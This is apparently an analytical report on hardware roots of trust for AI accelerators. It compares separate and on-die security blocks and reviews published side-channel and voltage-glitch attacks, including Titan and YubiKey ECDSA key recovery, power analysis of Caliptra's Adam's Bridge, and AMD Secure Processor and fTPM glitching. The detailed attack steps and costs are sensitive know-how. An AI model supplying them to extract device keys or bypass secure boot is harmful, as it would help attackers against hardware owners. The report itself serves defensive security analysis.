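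Noise from the accelerator helps protect an on-die block that shares its power supply, but only while the accelerator is working. Secure boot runs before the compute cores start working, and an owner can leave the cores idle while repeatedly requesting signatures. The attack is harder for a dishonest operator who has to keep a customer's job running, but they could still wait for a gap between jobs.

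*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) notes that GPUs tend to emit more observable signals than CPUs because they use more power and move more data. These signals help an attacker learn about the GPU's workload, but most of them are noise to an attacker who wants a key from the root of trust.

A small antenna picks up nearby circuits more strongly than distant ones, so an attacker who holds one over the security block can get some of the advantage that a separate power supply would give them, even while the compute cores are busy. The size of that advantage depends on the package and the size of the antenna, and theory gives no useful number for it.

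Noise matters much more if the block also uses masking, because the attacker then has to combine the measurements of two shares. In the simplest case, with one secret bit, the correlation of the combined signal is *r*² instead of *r*. Masking then raises the number of traces the attacker needs from 2,750 to about 277,000 on a quiet chip with *r* = 0.1, and from 277,000 to 2.8 billion on a noisy chip with *r* = 0.01. In this example, moving the block from a busy die to a quiet chip reduces the traces needed by a factor of about 10,000 if the block is well masked, compared with about 100 if it is unprotected.

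### How many attempts a fault attack needs

If each attempt to inject a fault has a probability *p* of making the chip skip a particular check, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If *p* is 0.0005 and each attempt requires a 4-second boot, the attacker needs an average of 2,000 attempts, which take about 2.2 hours. The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 2,000 attempts and 95% after 6,000, which take less than seven hours.

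A second check could help a great deal if the attacker must defeat both checks during the same boot. If the failures are independent, the chance of success per attempt is *p* × *p*, so the attacker needs 4 million attempts on average, or about 185 days. If the first success carried over to later boots, the attacker could defeat the checks one after the other in about 4,000 attempts, which would take less than five hours.

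The 185-day figure is also for a single device. An owner with a hundred accelerators and a hundred sets of equipment would expect the first success in less than two days.

How useful a successful attack is depends on the attacker's aim. Extracting an identity key takes only one success per chip, but an attacker who wants to run unapproved firmware has to repeat the fault after every restart, unless the first success allows a permanent change. Even then, two hours of attempts may be acceptable to the attacker if the machine then runs for months.

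### Why two checks on one supply are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two checks fail independently. Let *c* be the chance that the second check fails in a boot where the first has failed. The chance of defeating both is then *p* × *c*. The value of *c* equals *p* if the checks are independent, and the second check adds nothing if *c* is 1. If a single disturbance affects both checks and *c* is 0.2, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts, or about 11 hours.

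An attacker can expect a high *c* when two blocks share a supply. A dip in the supply voltage reaches both blocks, so a single dip can defeat two checks that run at the same time. If the checks run one after the other, the attacker can disturb the supply twice with the same equipment. The blocks also use the same kind of transistors, which tend to fail at similar voltages, so what the attacker learns about the first check is a good starting point for the second, especially if both blocks run the same boot code. For the same reasons, *c* may be high in designs that spread thousands of checks across a die.

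On H100 boards with the external chip, that chip and the FSP are separate pieces of silicon. If each check failed at the illustrative rate, an attacker who had to glitch both would need closer to 185 days than two hours. The two-hour figure applies to the GSP's loader, which only the FSP checks.

### What still crosses the boundary

A supply line carries disturbances into a device and also carries information out of it. *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability* (2024) describes a method for finding that information, which isolates a signal received through supply-voltage coupling and tests whether it correlates with secret values in the victim device's tasks. The first step is to inspect the signal's curves. Simple inspection does not work on every device, so the method uses correlation analysis when inspection shows nothing useful.

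Software can also attack through the power supply. Wang and Oswald observe that attackers often glitch CPUs physically, whereas fault attacks on GPUs frequently use voltage and frequency controls that software can reach. If the root of trust shares a supply or clock with the compute cores, hostile software that controls these settings might disturb the root of trust without anyone opening the server. A fixed supply and clock for the root of trust would prevent this. Android requires for the same reason that the main processor be unable to manipulate StrongBox's clock.

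Reset lines are harder to separate, because something has to start all the parts in the right order. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2022) presents a smartphone design made of domains that "share no hardware components". Each domain has its own processor and memory and communicates with other domains only through hardware mailboxes. The design still has a common power management unit, which takes commands from a resource manager that the other domains do not trust. A hostile resource manager could reset a domain in the middle of its work, so the design includes a "reset guard", a small circuit that blocks resets until the current mailbox session runs out.

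The reset guard works against hostile software but not against someone who can disconnect the battery. The prototype also uses a chip that combines a processor with programmable logic, so its "physically isolated" domains share a piece of silicon. This is reasonable for containing malicious programs, which is the design's purpose, but a voltage glitch, a heat source or a strong electromagnetic pulse could still affect several domains at once.

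Manufacturers run debug wiring across the boundary because they need it to find defects in new chips and diagnose returned ones. They usually disable debug access with a few stored settings. A fault that makes the chip misread those settings at start-up could give an attacker access to the block without breaking its cryptography. OpenTitan limits the damage by deriving different keys in test mode, but the debug port might still give the attacker control of the processor.

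### What a separate regulator and sensors change

If the security block's own voltage regulator reduced the block's signal on the main supply tenfold and left the noise unchanged, *r* would fall from 0.1 to about 0.01 and the attacker would need a hundred times as many traces. The regulator offers little protection against an antenna or an electromagnetic pulse directly above the block. Some regulators need a capacitor outside the chip, and the pin that connects it lets the attacker bypass the regulator.

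A separate chip with an ordinary supply has no such barrier. Any regulator it has sits exposed on the board, where an attacker can disconnect it and supply the voltage directly. An accelerator's main supply may be harder to glitch. It delivers hundreds of amperes and has a large bank of capacitors to keep the voltage steady, so forcing a short, sharp dip takes more effort than on a small chip that draws a few milliamperes. A designer who moves the root of trust to its own chip therefore loses some incidental protection and has to design a replacement for it.

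Sensors can change the calculation more than a regulator can, but the benefit depends on the response. Suppose that half of all attempts set off an alarm, and that 1 attempt in 2,000 still succeeds undetected. If the alarm only resets the chip, the attacker loses a few seconds and tries again, so the expected time hardly changes. If the first alarm permanently erases the keys, the attacker's chance of success on any one chip is about:

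0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.5) ≈ 0.1%

The attacker would use up about a thousand chips for each success. That would stop a thief with one stolen card. An owner with ten thousand cards could attempt the attack, but it would be worthwhile only if a single success were worth the price of a thousand accelerators.

Permanent erasure can also harm honest users, since a false alarm would destroy the identity of an expensive machine. The case for separation is stronger here because a block with a quiet power supply should produce fewer false alarms, so its maker can choose a harsher response.

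### The wire between two chips

An external root of trust that checks the accelerator's firmware must enforce its decision over exposed wiring between the chips, either by passing on the firmware it has checked or by sending a signal that allows the accelerator to start. An attacker who can change the firmware on that wiring or imitate the signal does not have to glitch the external chip. In the calculation with two checks, this raises the chance of defeating one of them to nearly 1, and the expected number of attempts falls from 4 million back to 2,000.

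Encrypting and authenticating the messages would close this gap, but the accelerator then needs its own key to check them. It has to store and protect this key, and run trustworthy code before any other firmware starts. These are the tasks of a root of trust, so an external chip with a secure link can only supplement the on-die root of trust, not replace it.

Yao and colleagues describe the two placements from a software perspective. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard tamper-resistant security chip, connects to the main processor over a bus and traditionally measures the machine as a whole. Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment inside the processor, needs attestation of individual programs, so Intel built the root of trust into the processor. This avoids the bus but gives an already very complex processor even more responsibility. The same trade-off applies to physical attacks,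 because a separate root of trust communicates over an exposed wire, while an integrated one depends on a large, complicated chip.

### Finding and shielding the block

An attacker who wants to probe a chip must first find the right place on it. If the security functions are scattered across an 800-square-millimetre die, the attacker may have to reconstruct a lot of circuitry before finding a wire that carries a key. A separated block is much easier to recognise because its processor, memory and fuses are close together, often with a clear border and their own power connections. An external chip requires no search because its part number is on the package.

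An external chip is also cheaper to practise on, because attackers destroy specimens while learning to open a package safely, and a small security controller costs far less than a data-centre accelerator. Security controllers also often use older manufacturing processes, whose larger features are easier to see and probe. These differences matter only if the external chip holds what the attacker wants. For example, probing it would not reveal an identity key stored in the accelerator's own fuses.

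A compact block is also easier to protect. A designer can cover it with a mesh of fine wires that carry changing signals, and have the chip erase its keys if somebody cuts or short-circuits a wire. The mesh takes up wiring layers that a high-performance chip needs for power and data. Losing that space over one square millimetre is tolerable, but losing it over 800 would probably make the accelerator uncompetitive. It is also practical to encrypt the memory and scramble the internal buses of a small block.

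Most large accelerators sit upside down in their packages, with the wiring facing the circuit board. Removing the lid and any cooling plate exposes the back of the silicon, which a mesh in the wiring layers does not cover. Infrared light passes through silicon, so some optical attacks can work from that side. Separation by itself makes the target of a probing attack easier to find. It helps the defender only if the designer takes advantage of the root of trust's small area to shield the side the attacker will use.

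### Predictions

Each entry in the table compares a separated root of trust with a chip that runs the same security functions in its main logic and has the same countermeasures. "Easier" and "harder" mean easier or harder for the attacker. The predictions about wires and software-controlled voltage are the firmest, because they follow from whether a connection exists. The predictions about antennas, pulses and lasers are less firm, because they depend more on the package and on how precisely the attacker can aim.

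| Attack | On-die block, shared supply | On-die block, own regulator and clock | Separate die in the same package | External chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring power at the supply pins | Little change; noise helps only while the accelerator is busy | Harder | Harder with an internal regulator; easier if its supply has its own pins | Easier |
| Measuring radiation with a nearby antenna | Slightly easier, because the source is compact | Slightly easier | Easier | Easier |
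| Voltage or clock glitch | Little change | Harder | Harder with its own internal regulator and clock | Easier against the chip alone; much harder if the accelerator repeats the check |
| Electromagnetic pulse or laser | Slightly easier to aim | Slightly easier to aim | Easier to aim | Easier against the chip alone; much harder if the accelerator repeats the check |
| Faults through software-controlled voltage or frequency | Little change | Harder | Harder with its own supply and clock | Much harder |
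| Probing the silicon | Easier to locate, cheaper to shield | Easier to locate, cheaper to shield | Easier to locate, cheaper to shield | Easiest to locate and practise on, cheaper to shield |
| Tapping or altering the link to the accelerator | No exposed link | No exposed link | Possible only after opening the package | Easier, unless both ends authenticate the messages |

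## Laboratory measurements of power and electromagnetic leakage

In theory, an unprotected secret should be easier to measure on a quiet security chip than on a busy accelerator. NinjaLab, a security laboratory in Montpellier, has done the most detailed public experiments on such chips. In 2021 and 2024 it recovered private keys from two chips designed to keep keys safe. Neither shares silicon with another processor, so both are as separate as an external root of trust. The work closest to accelerators is on Adam's Bridge, the block that Caliptra uses for post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand a future quantum computer.

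### The Google Titan security key

The Titan security key is a small token that helps prove a user's identity at login. A security chip from NXP, the A7005, creates and holds the token's keys, and an ordinary microcontroller passes messages in and out. Despite its name, the token does not contain the Titan chip that Google uses on its servers. Lomne and Roche (2021), in *A Side Journey to Titan*, recovered a private key from the NXP chip by recording its electromagnetic emissions while it signed. They opened the casing, dissolved the package above the chip with acid and held a small antenna over the exposed silicon. The chip kept working. Their equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer.

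The token signs with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. For each signature the chip picks a secret random number *k*, called a nonce, and publishes two numbers, *R* and *s*. *R* depends only on *k*, and *s* is:

*s* = (*h* + *R* × *d*) / *k*

Here *h* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. Rearranging the equation gives:

*d* = (*k* × *s* − *h*) / *R*

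Everything on the right except *k* is public, so anyone who learns a single nonce can calculate the private key. Fragments of many nonces are also enough, because a technique called lattice reduction can find the key that fits them all.

Nobody can load a known key into a Titan token, so it is hard to test an interpretation of its emissions. Lomne and Roche therefore practised on NXP smart cards, which cost about €20 each, appeared to use the same cryptographic library, and let them choose the keys. They could also run signature verification on the cards, which involves no secrets. NXP had weakened some countermeasures for verification, probably to save time, and by comparing it with signing, Lomne and Roche learned how the protected signing operation worked.

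NXP's code processed the nonce two bits at a time. If both bits were zero, the calculation needed no addition, but the chip performed a dummy one so that every step would look alike. The emissions still revealed some information about which stored value the chip was adding. Because of the dummy additions, the researchers could sometimes be certain that a bit was 0, but never that it was 1.

Using 4,000 signatures from a practice card, the researchers identified an average of 27.5 zero bits in each 256-bit nonce. Most of these bits were useless because the lattice method needs several known bits in a row. Only 180 nonces had at least five consecutive known zeros, and the researchers had misread 5 of the 180. They ran the method on random groups of 80 nonces until one group gave the right key, which took a few tens of attempts at about 100 seconds each.

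Lomne and Roche recorded 6,000 signatures from the Titan token in about six hours, which left 156 usable nonces, 7 of them wrong. A few tens of attempts were again enough. Developing the attack took more than four months, but they estimate that repeating it would take less than a day.

NXP confirmed that versions of its elliptic-curve library up to 2.9 were vulnerable on both affected chip families. SecurityWeek reported that Google acknowledged the research but decided it did not qualify for a bounty because the flaw was in NXP's product. According to PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*, Google also said that the attack did not materially undermine the token's protection against remote attackers. That defence is reasonable for a login token, which exists mainly to stop phishing, but it would be weak for an accelerator's root of trust if the attacker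 owns the accelerator.

Lomne and Roche proposed two fixes. One adds a random multiple of a public constant to the nonce, which changes the bits the chip processes without changing the result. The other re-randomises the stored values before each use, which would remove the leak entirely. Both fixes change the cryptographic library and don't affect the chip's physical separation.

### EUCLEAK

In 2024 NinjaLab broke another ECDSA implementation, this time in the Infineon security chip inside the YubiKey 5, a competing login token. Roche's *EUCLEAK* traces the leak to the division by *k*. Infineon's code did this division with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. The chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed these timing differences.

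Infineon had included a countermeasure here too, first multiplying the nonce by a random 32-bit number so that the timing revealed only the product. But that number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. An attacker who knows the product can divide it by each value in turn, calculate the *R* that each candidate nonce would produce, and stop when one matches the published *R*.

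A 128-bit random number would have made the search impossible. Lomne and Roche recommended blinding a different step of ECDSA with random values at least half as long as the curve's order, or at least 128 bits for the curve in the Titan token.

The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, according to SC Media, and certification of the affected chips did not expose it. NinjaLab began disclosing it in April 2024, and Infineon confirmed in July that it had patched its library. Yubico's advisory covers login tokens and the YubiHSM 2, a small module that stores keys for servers, which makes its role closer to that of a root of trust. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* reports Yubico's assessment that an attacker would need the device, detailed knowledge of the target account and specialised hardware.

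Yubico has since replaced Infineon's library with its own, and YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable. In late 2024 the security consultancy NCC Group was asked to duplicate NinjaLab's attack, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes that work.

### Power analysis of Adam's Bridge, step by step

Login tokens differ from accelerators in almost every respect except the use of a signing key. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, came closer in 2025 by attacking Caliptra's own signature hardware. ML-DSA is the US standard for post-quantum signatures. At the centre of its signing process is the equation:

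*z* = *y* + *c* × *s*₁

The secret key includes *s*₁, and *y* is a temporary value that hides it. The signature contains *z* and the information needed to calculate *c*. Each of the four is a polynomial with 256 coefficients or a list of such polynomials.

Before multiplying, the hardware applies the number theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform. Each multiplication then involves just one coefficient of *c* and one of *s*₁. This speeds up the calculation but also lets an attacker work on the secret one coefficient at a time. The version of ML-DSA in Adam's Bridge has 7 × 256 = 1,792 coefficients in *s*₁, each with 8,380,417 possible values after the transform. An attacker could not feasibly guess them all together, but guessing them separately takes at most about 15 billion guesses.

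The attack uses correlation power analysis to recover the coefficients one at a time. The attacker makes the chip sign thousands of different messages and records a trace for each. Because *c* is known for every signature, the attacker can calculate the intermediate value that each guess at a coefficient would produce, and predict how many bits switch as that value enters or leaves a register. The attacker keeps the guess whose predictions correlate best with the traces.

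Suppose that one guess predicts 4, 15 and 9 switching bits for three signatures, and that the measured power is low, high and intermediate. That guess fits the measurements, while another that predicts 12, 5 and 10 does not. With only three signatures, many wrong guesses would fit by chance and noise would hide some right ones, so the attacker needs thousands of signatures.

Two features of Adam's Bridge made the attack easier. The first was a shortcut, based on the special form of the number 8,380,417, for reducing each product to the range of allowed values. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh found that this step leaked. The second was a security measure that clears registers after use so that secrets do not remain in them. When a register changes from a secret value to zero, the bits that switch are exactly those that were 1, so an attacker can predict the power use without knowing what else the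 register had held.

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh report a 99.99% success rate with 10,000 traces. Two earlier correlation attacks on hardware for Dilithium, the scheme ML-DSA is derived from, needed 66,000 and 70,000 traces. By the trace-count formula, 10,000 traces correspond to a correlation of about 0.05.

### How far the Adam's Bridge result carries over

Saarinen (2025) notes in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* that the attack targeted the late October 2024 version of the design, running on an FPGA, a programmable chip that can imitate other circuits. An FPGA does not reproduce an accelerator's power network, package or background noise, so an attack on a finished accelerator could need a very different number of traces.

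It is also unclear how much of the key the attack recovers. According to the paper's abstract, an attacker can extract the secret keys, but the contributions section lists only "partial secret key coefficients". If the method works on each coefficient in turn, recovering the rest would take more computation but few or no extra measurements. A demonstration on all 1,792 coefficients would still be stronger evidence. Azarderakhsh is also chief executive of PQSecure, a post-quantum security company, so he may have a commercial interest in showing that existing designs are weak.

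In the attack scenario, the attacker feeds Caliptra many different firmware images and measures its leakage while it signs a certificate for each. At an illustrative rate of one boot every four seconds, collecting 10,000 traces would take about 11 hours. But secure boot should reject firmware that lacks a valid signature, and an owner has only a few genuine versions to choose from. A key that signs attestation reports would be more exposed, because each request contains a new random number, so the key signs a different message each time.

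Karabulut and Azarderakhsh also blame Adam's Bridge's use of deterministic ML-DSA, in which the same key and message always give the same signature. They argue that adding randomness would greatly weaken the attack by making *c* unpredictable. This seems too optimistic, because the attacker can calculate *c* from the finished signature. Randomness would stop an attacker from repeating the same signature to average out noise, which is a smaller benefit.

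### Adam's Bridge after masking

Masking the secret is a more direct fix than randomising the signatures. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, by the Microsoft security architects Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, lists built-in side-channel countermeasures among the block's features. This Karabulut is not the one who attacked the design. By version 1.0, in May 2025, Adam's Bridge masked the first stage of the inverse NTT and the multiplication that the earlier attack had targeted, but it left the secret key unmasked in other steps.

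Saarinen tested this version in simulation. His program counted how many bits in the circuit changed in each clock cycle and used the count as a substitute for power. He compared the counts for signatures made with one fixed secret against those for signatures made with random secrets. If power use doesn't depend on the secret, the two groups should look the same. A statistic called *t* measures the difference between them, and evaluators usually treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of leakage.

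With 11,000 simulated traces, Saarinen found a value of 185.5 where the hardware unpacks the secret key at the start of signing. He also found absolute values between about 54 and 81 in parts of the multiplication and transform hardware, including a masked unit. He suggested that those circuits might contain bugs.

These values do not mean that an attacker could extract the key with 11,000 measurements. Simulated traces have no electrical noise, so detecting a leak takes far fewer of them than it would with an oscilloscope. Saarinen cautions that leakage alone doesn't imply efficient key recovery. He also says the speed of Adam's Bridge may protect it in practice, because the hardware moves many bits at once and an observer learns little about each one.

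The designers left key generation unprotected because they reasoned that an attacker couldn't exploit it without profiling, which means first learning a chip's leakage patterns on another device. Correlation power analysis needs varied inputs, and key generation has none that the attacker can vary. This reasoning doesn't cover an owner of many identical accelerators, who could profile some of them and use the results to attack the rest.

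Chip area is a poor reason for leaving these gaps. The protected block occupies 0.114 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process, about 0.014% of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die. Even a block ten times larger would use less than 0.2% of the die. Saarinen says other secure ML-DSA designs are only 10% to 30% of the size of Adam's Bridge, so more thorough masking need not make the block larger. The bigger problem is that the design is fixed in hardware, so nobody can patch a weak circuit after the chip leaves the factory.

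Analyses from 2026 still find fault with the partial masking. According to *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), the hardware recombines the two shares after the first stage of the inverse transform. The remaining stages (seven for ML-DSA) rely mainly on shuffling, which changes the order of operations from run to run. Each stage effectively has 64 possible orders, or six bits of uncertainty.

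*Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026) identifies a separate problem in the masked hardware, where signals from the two shares meet without fresh randomness. The paper's project counted 8,487 such points in 30 modules, and one of its papers claims full key recovery under "realistic noise assumptions". The count comes from the circuit's structure, and the key recovery depends on how closely the assumed noise matches that of a real chip. Measurements on silicon would be needed to show whether the attack is practical.

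Adam's Bridge 2.0 became part of Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) describes its masking as extending across a multi-stage inverse transform, which seems more complete than the masking described in the other two analyses. The three analyses may cover different versions or configurations. A customer therefore needs to know which release a chip contains and which protections its maker has switched on, since designs described as "Caliptra inside" could differ considerably in leakage.

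### OpenTitan and commercial accelerators

As designed, OpenTitan's masking is more extensive, because it keeps the root key in two shares from storage through to the hash engine. The project publishes software for measuring leakage from its cryptographic blocks, on FPGAs and on finished chips, so any company that puts those blocks into a product can repeat the tests. The company would need to do so, because a good result on OpenTitan's own chip does not guarantee one on an accelerator with a different physical layout.

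No public study up to early October 2026 appears to have recovered a key from the root of trust of a data-centre accelerator by measuring its power use or electromagnetic emissions. This is weak evidence that the devices are secure. NinjaLab's researchers needed months to attack the Titan token, even though they had €20 cards to practise on. Because Nvidia's firmware is closed, attackers have no equally cheap device to practise on, and to hold an antenna close to an accelerator's die they must work around the cooling system that the chip needs while it runs. Someone who succeeded might also keep the method secret.

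Because Caliptra's and OpenTitan's designs are open, an attacker can load their code onto an FPGA and study it with known keys and unlimited attempts, as NinjaLab did with the smart cards. Independent researchers can do the same before the chips reach customers, and they found the weaknesses in Adam's Bridge this way.

### Whether separation or cryptography decided the results

Two comparisons help distinguish the effect of separation from that of the cryptography. NXP's smart cards and the Titan token had different packages and somewhat different chips, but apparently ran the same library, and the same attack worked on both. Older and newer YubiKeys both keep their keys in a separate security chip, but the newer ones use a new library that removed the weakness. In both cases, whether the attack worked depended on the ECDSA implementation, and separation was not enough to prevent it.

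The Adam's Bridge attack also succeeded because the implementation left the leaking step unmasked. The experiment did not test the effect of physical separation, because the block ran on an FPGA without an accelerator around it.

None of these experiments measured how much an attacker's work changes when the root of trust is on a separate chip. That would require testing the same cryptographic block twice, once on its own chip and once on a die with compute cores that the experimenter can switch between busy and idle. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the prediction that a separate chip makes an unprotected key easier to measure is still based on theory.

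## Laboratory fault attacks on security processors and security chips

The AMD Secure Processor is the clearest public test of whether an on-die boundary stops fault injection. It is a small Arm processor with its own memory, on the same die as the main cores of AMD's server, desktop and laptop chips. It starts before those cores, checks the firmware and holds keys that they cannot read. AMD used to call it the Platform Security Processor, which is also the name of the block on its Instinct accelerators. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers reported disturbing the supply voltage to run their own code on it in four successive generations of AMD chips.

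### EPYC server processors

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked three EPYC server processors, one each from the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. These were the only generations then on sale that supported SEV, AMD's trusted execution environment for virtual machines. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that only the secure processor can access, so that a data centre's own administrators cannot read a customer's data.

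At power-on, the secure processor's boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard. It hashes the key and compares the result with a value stored in the ROM. If the two match, it uses the key to check the rest of the firmware. The researchers put their own public key in the flash, signed their own firmware with the matching private key, and briefly lowered the supply voltage during the comparison. When the fault worked, the processor accepted their key, and the later signature checks passed without further faults. The FSP on an H100 has to make a similar comparison when the driver sends it a public key.

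The equipment consisted mainly of a microcontroller board for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. A failed attempt cost just over three seconds, so the researchers could make about 1,100 attempts an hour. Their results with the best settings for each chip were:

| Processor | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 (Zen 1) | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% |
| EPYC 7272 (Zen 2) | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% |
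| EPYC 72F3 (Zen 3) | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% |

Buhren and colleagues report an average wait for a success of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The success rates alone would imply about 27 and 41 minutes, but the successes were unevenly spread over time, so none of these figures is a reliable maximum. Each of the newer chips had only six successes, so the differences between generations could also be due to chance and are not good evidence that AMD had made Zen 3 harder to glitch.

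Finding the right settings took longer than carrying out the attack with them. On each chip, the researchers spent about half an hour narrowing the range of settings by hand, and an automatic search then produced a first success in less than six hours. Over the whole study, they made 486,695 attempts on the Zen 3 chip, which took nearly 18 days of continuous glitching. Someone who repeats the attack can skip most of this searching and testing.

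### What the attackers gained

By controlling the secure processor, Buhren and colleagues could read a customer's virtual machine in two ways. One used an SEV debugging command that decrypts a machine's memory. The firmware normally refuses this command unless the customer has allowed debugging, but on a Zen 2 system the researchers installed firmware that ignored the customer's choice. The attestation report would not reveal the change, because it measures the virtual machine and not the SEV firmware.

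The second route uses the keys that sign attestation reports. The researchers extracted the secrets behind these keys from all three chips. An attacker could do the same on a purchased processor, then use its key to forge a report and get a customer's virtual machine moved to a host the attacker controls. AMD responded that the attack needs physical access, according to TechRadar's *AMD hardware security tricks can be bypassed with a shock of electricity*. The article concluded that this made any real-world implications moot, but that overlooks the second route, in which the attacker never has to touch the victim's server.

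For the Zen 3 generation, AMD had introduced signing keys tied to firmware versions, so that a key stolen through a firmware flaw would become useless after an update. The chip starts from a fused secret *s*₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly. For a single component with version number *v*, the secret is:

*s*ᵥ = H(H(…H(*s*₂₅₅)…)), with 255 − *v* applications of the hash H

Anyone who holds *s*ᵥ can calculate the secrets for older versions by hashing again, but cannot reverse the hash to get newer ones. The real scheme chains several components together in this way. It is weak because the version number comes from the firmware header, which is chosen by whoever signs the firmware. The researchers set the version in their own firmware's header to 255, received the secret at the top of the chain, and derived valid signing keys for every combination of versions.

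Buhren and colleagues recommend deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does. An attacker who glitched the chip would then get only the keys derived from their own firmware. The H100 and Caliptra already derive their attestation keys from firmware measurements, so stealing keys this way should fail against them. This protection works only if the boot ROM makes the original secret inaccessible before it hands over control, and the fault doesn't prevent it from doing so.

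### Why the boundary did not help

On the EPYC boards, the secure processor had its own voltage domain and regulator, separate from the main cores' supply. But the regulator was on the motherboard and received commands over exposed wiring, so the researchers could send it their own. A separate power supply makes glitching harder only if the attacker cannot access the regulator.

Separation also made the secure processor a convenient target. An earlier attack, VoltPillager, had used the same kind of access against Intel's SGX, which runs protected code on the main processor cores. Buhren and colleagues preferred to attack the separate processor because it starts as soon as the chip has power, so after a crash the attacker can reset the machine and try again without loading a virtual machine first. One success also gives access to any virtual machine on the host, whatever software it runs.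 The two attacks had different targets and aims, so the comparison is imperfect, but it provides no evidence that moving the secrets to their own processor made glitching harder.

Buhren and colleagues doubt that a simple change to the power supply would be enough. If AMD added authentication to the regulator's commands, an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would still leave the chip exposed to electromagnetic pulses. They consider voltage monitoring more promising and cite an NVIDIA patent in which circuits in separate voltage domains monitor one another's supplies. The argument for separating power is clear here, because a disturbance in one domain would not necessarily disable the detector in another. However, they warn that some glitches might cause a fault without triggering the detector.

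### The firmware TPM

Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, applied the glitch to a Lenovo laptop and two desktop processors, from AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. Many AMD computers run the TPM's functions as a program on the secure processor instead of using a separate TPM. The attack equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that removed the need for soldering. With practice, the researchers could complete an attack on a new machine in two to three hours.

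A firmware TPM keeps its permanent data in the motherboard's flash chip, encrypted with keys derived from a secret unique to the processor. Since that secret never changes, an attacker has to glitch each processor only once. After that, copying the flash and decrypting its contents takes about 15 minutes. Jacob and colleagues note that an attacker could glitch the processor before a laptop reaches its owner and return later to copy the data. An accelerator intercepted during shipping would face the same risk if its root of trust relied on a permanent secret in this way.

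AMD stored the processor's secret in a read-protected area of the cryptographic engine to keep software from reading it. On Zen 2 and earlier chips, the engine allowed an encryption key to span protected and unprotected memory. The researchers could therefore use a key with 15 known bytes and one secret byte, try all 256 possible values of the secret byte, and then repeat the process for the next one.

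AMD closed this gap in Zen 3, but the researchers could still derive the TPM's keys. The TPM first used the secret in a calculation with a constant input. The researchers had the engine repeat that calculation and copied the output, from which all later keys were derived. A key vault can therefore keep the root secret hidden and still fail to protect the data if the engine releases an intermediate value that is just as useful. Caliptra's processor likewise cannot read keys in the vault, and the protection there depends on which outputs the engines are allowed to return to software.

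The attack exposed everything the TPM protected, including the keys for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. By default, the TPM releases BitLocker's key only if the machine has started with the expected firmware. But the TPM's software enforces this condition, and the encryption itself doesn't depend on it, so an attacker with the TPM's internal keys can ignore it. If an AI developer locked model weights to approved firmware in the same way, an attacker with those keys could bypass that lock too.

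Adding a PIN helped only if the software used it in the encryption. BitLocker does this, so the attacker still had to guess the PIN, but the secure processor could no longer limit guesses. Jacob and colleagues estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN would take half a second, compared with 3.5 days on a separate TPM that allows one guess every ten minutes. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll left the PIN check to the TPM, so the attacker didn't need the PIN.

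### Firmware TPM against separate TPM

TPMs allow an unusually direct comparison of on-die and external roots of trust, because the same standard exists both as firmware on the processor and as a separate chip. Jacob and colleagues consider the firmware version safer for releasing a disk key at start-up, because an attacker can read the key from a separate chip's wiring more easily than they can glitch the processor. For private keys that never leave the TPM, they prefer the separate chip, since they knew of no attack that had extracted such a chip's complete contents.

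The second half of this verdict rests partly on the absence of published attacks. Jacob and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that signing time depended on secret data in both a separate TPM by STMicroelectronics and Intel's firmware TPM, and both companies had to issue updates. Still, the distinction applies well to accelerators. A chip's identity key can stay inside the root of trust for its whole life, while a key that decrypts model weights must go to whichever part of the machine does the decryption.

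### Zen 4 and AMD's threat model

AMD rated the vulnerability "High" in its August 2023 security bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, which listed desktop and mobile products from the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. AMD said that physical attacks were outside the threat model for these products, and that it believed the method worked only on individual machines and with prolonged access.

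AMD suggested a mitigation for computers that also have an external root of trust on the board (an embedded security controller or a platform root of trust). AMD thus proposed a second chip as the remedy for a weakness in an on-die block. The bulletin does not explain how the mitigation would work. Presumably the external chip would check the flash before the secure processor reads it and reject the attacker's public key, which would resemble the double check on some H100 boards. No published experiment has measured how much this helps.

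Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), a database entry for an AMD bulletin of 12 August 2025, covers voltage fault injection on the Ryzen 8600G, a processor from the newer Zen 4 generation. The fault could again allow the firmware-TPM attack, and could also let an attacker bypass Platform Secure Boot, which checks the computer's start-up firmware. The entry gives the title of the researchers' report as "Code Execution on Zen 4 PSP using Voltage Fault Injection". AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model. Without a published success rate, we can't tell whether Zen 4 was harder to break than Zen 3.

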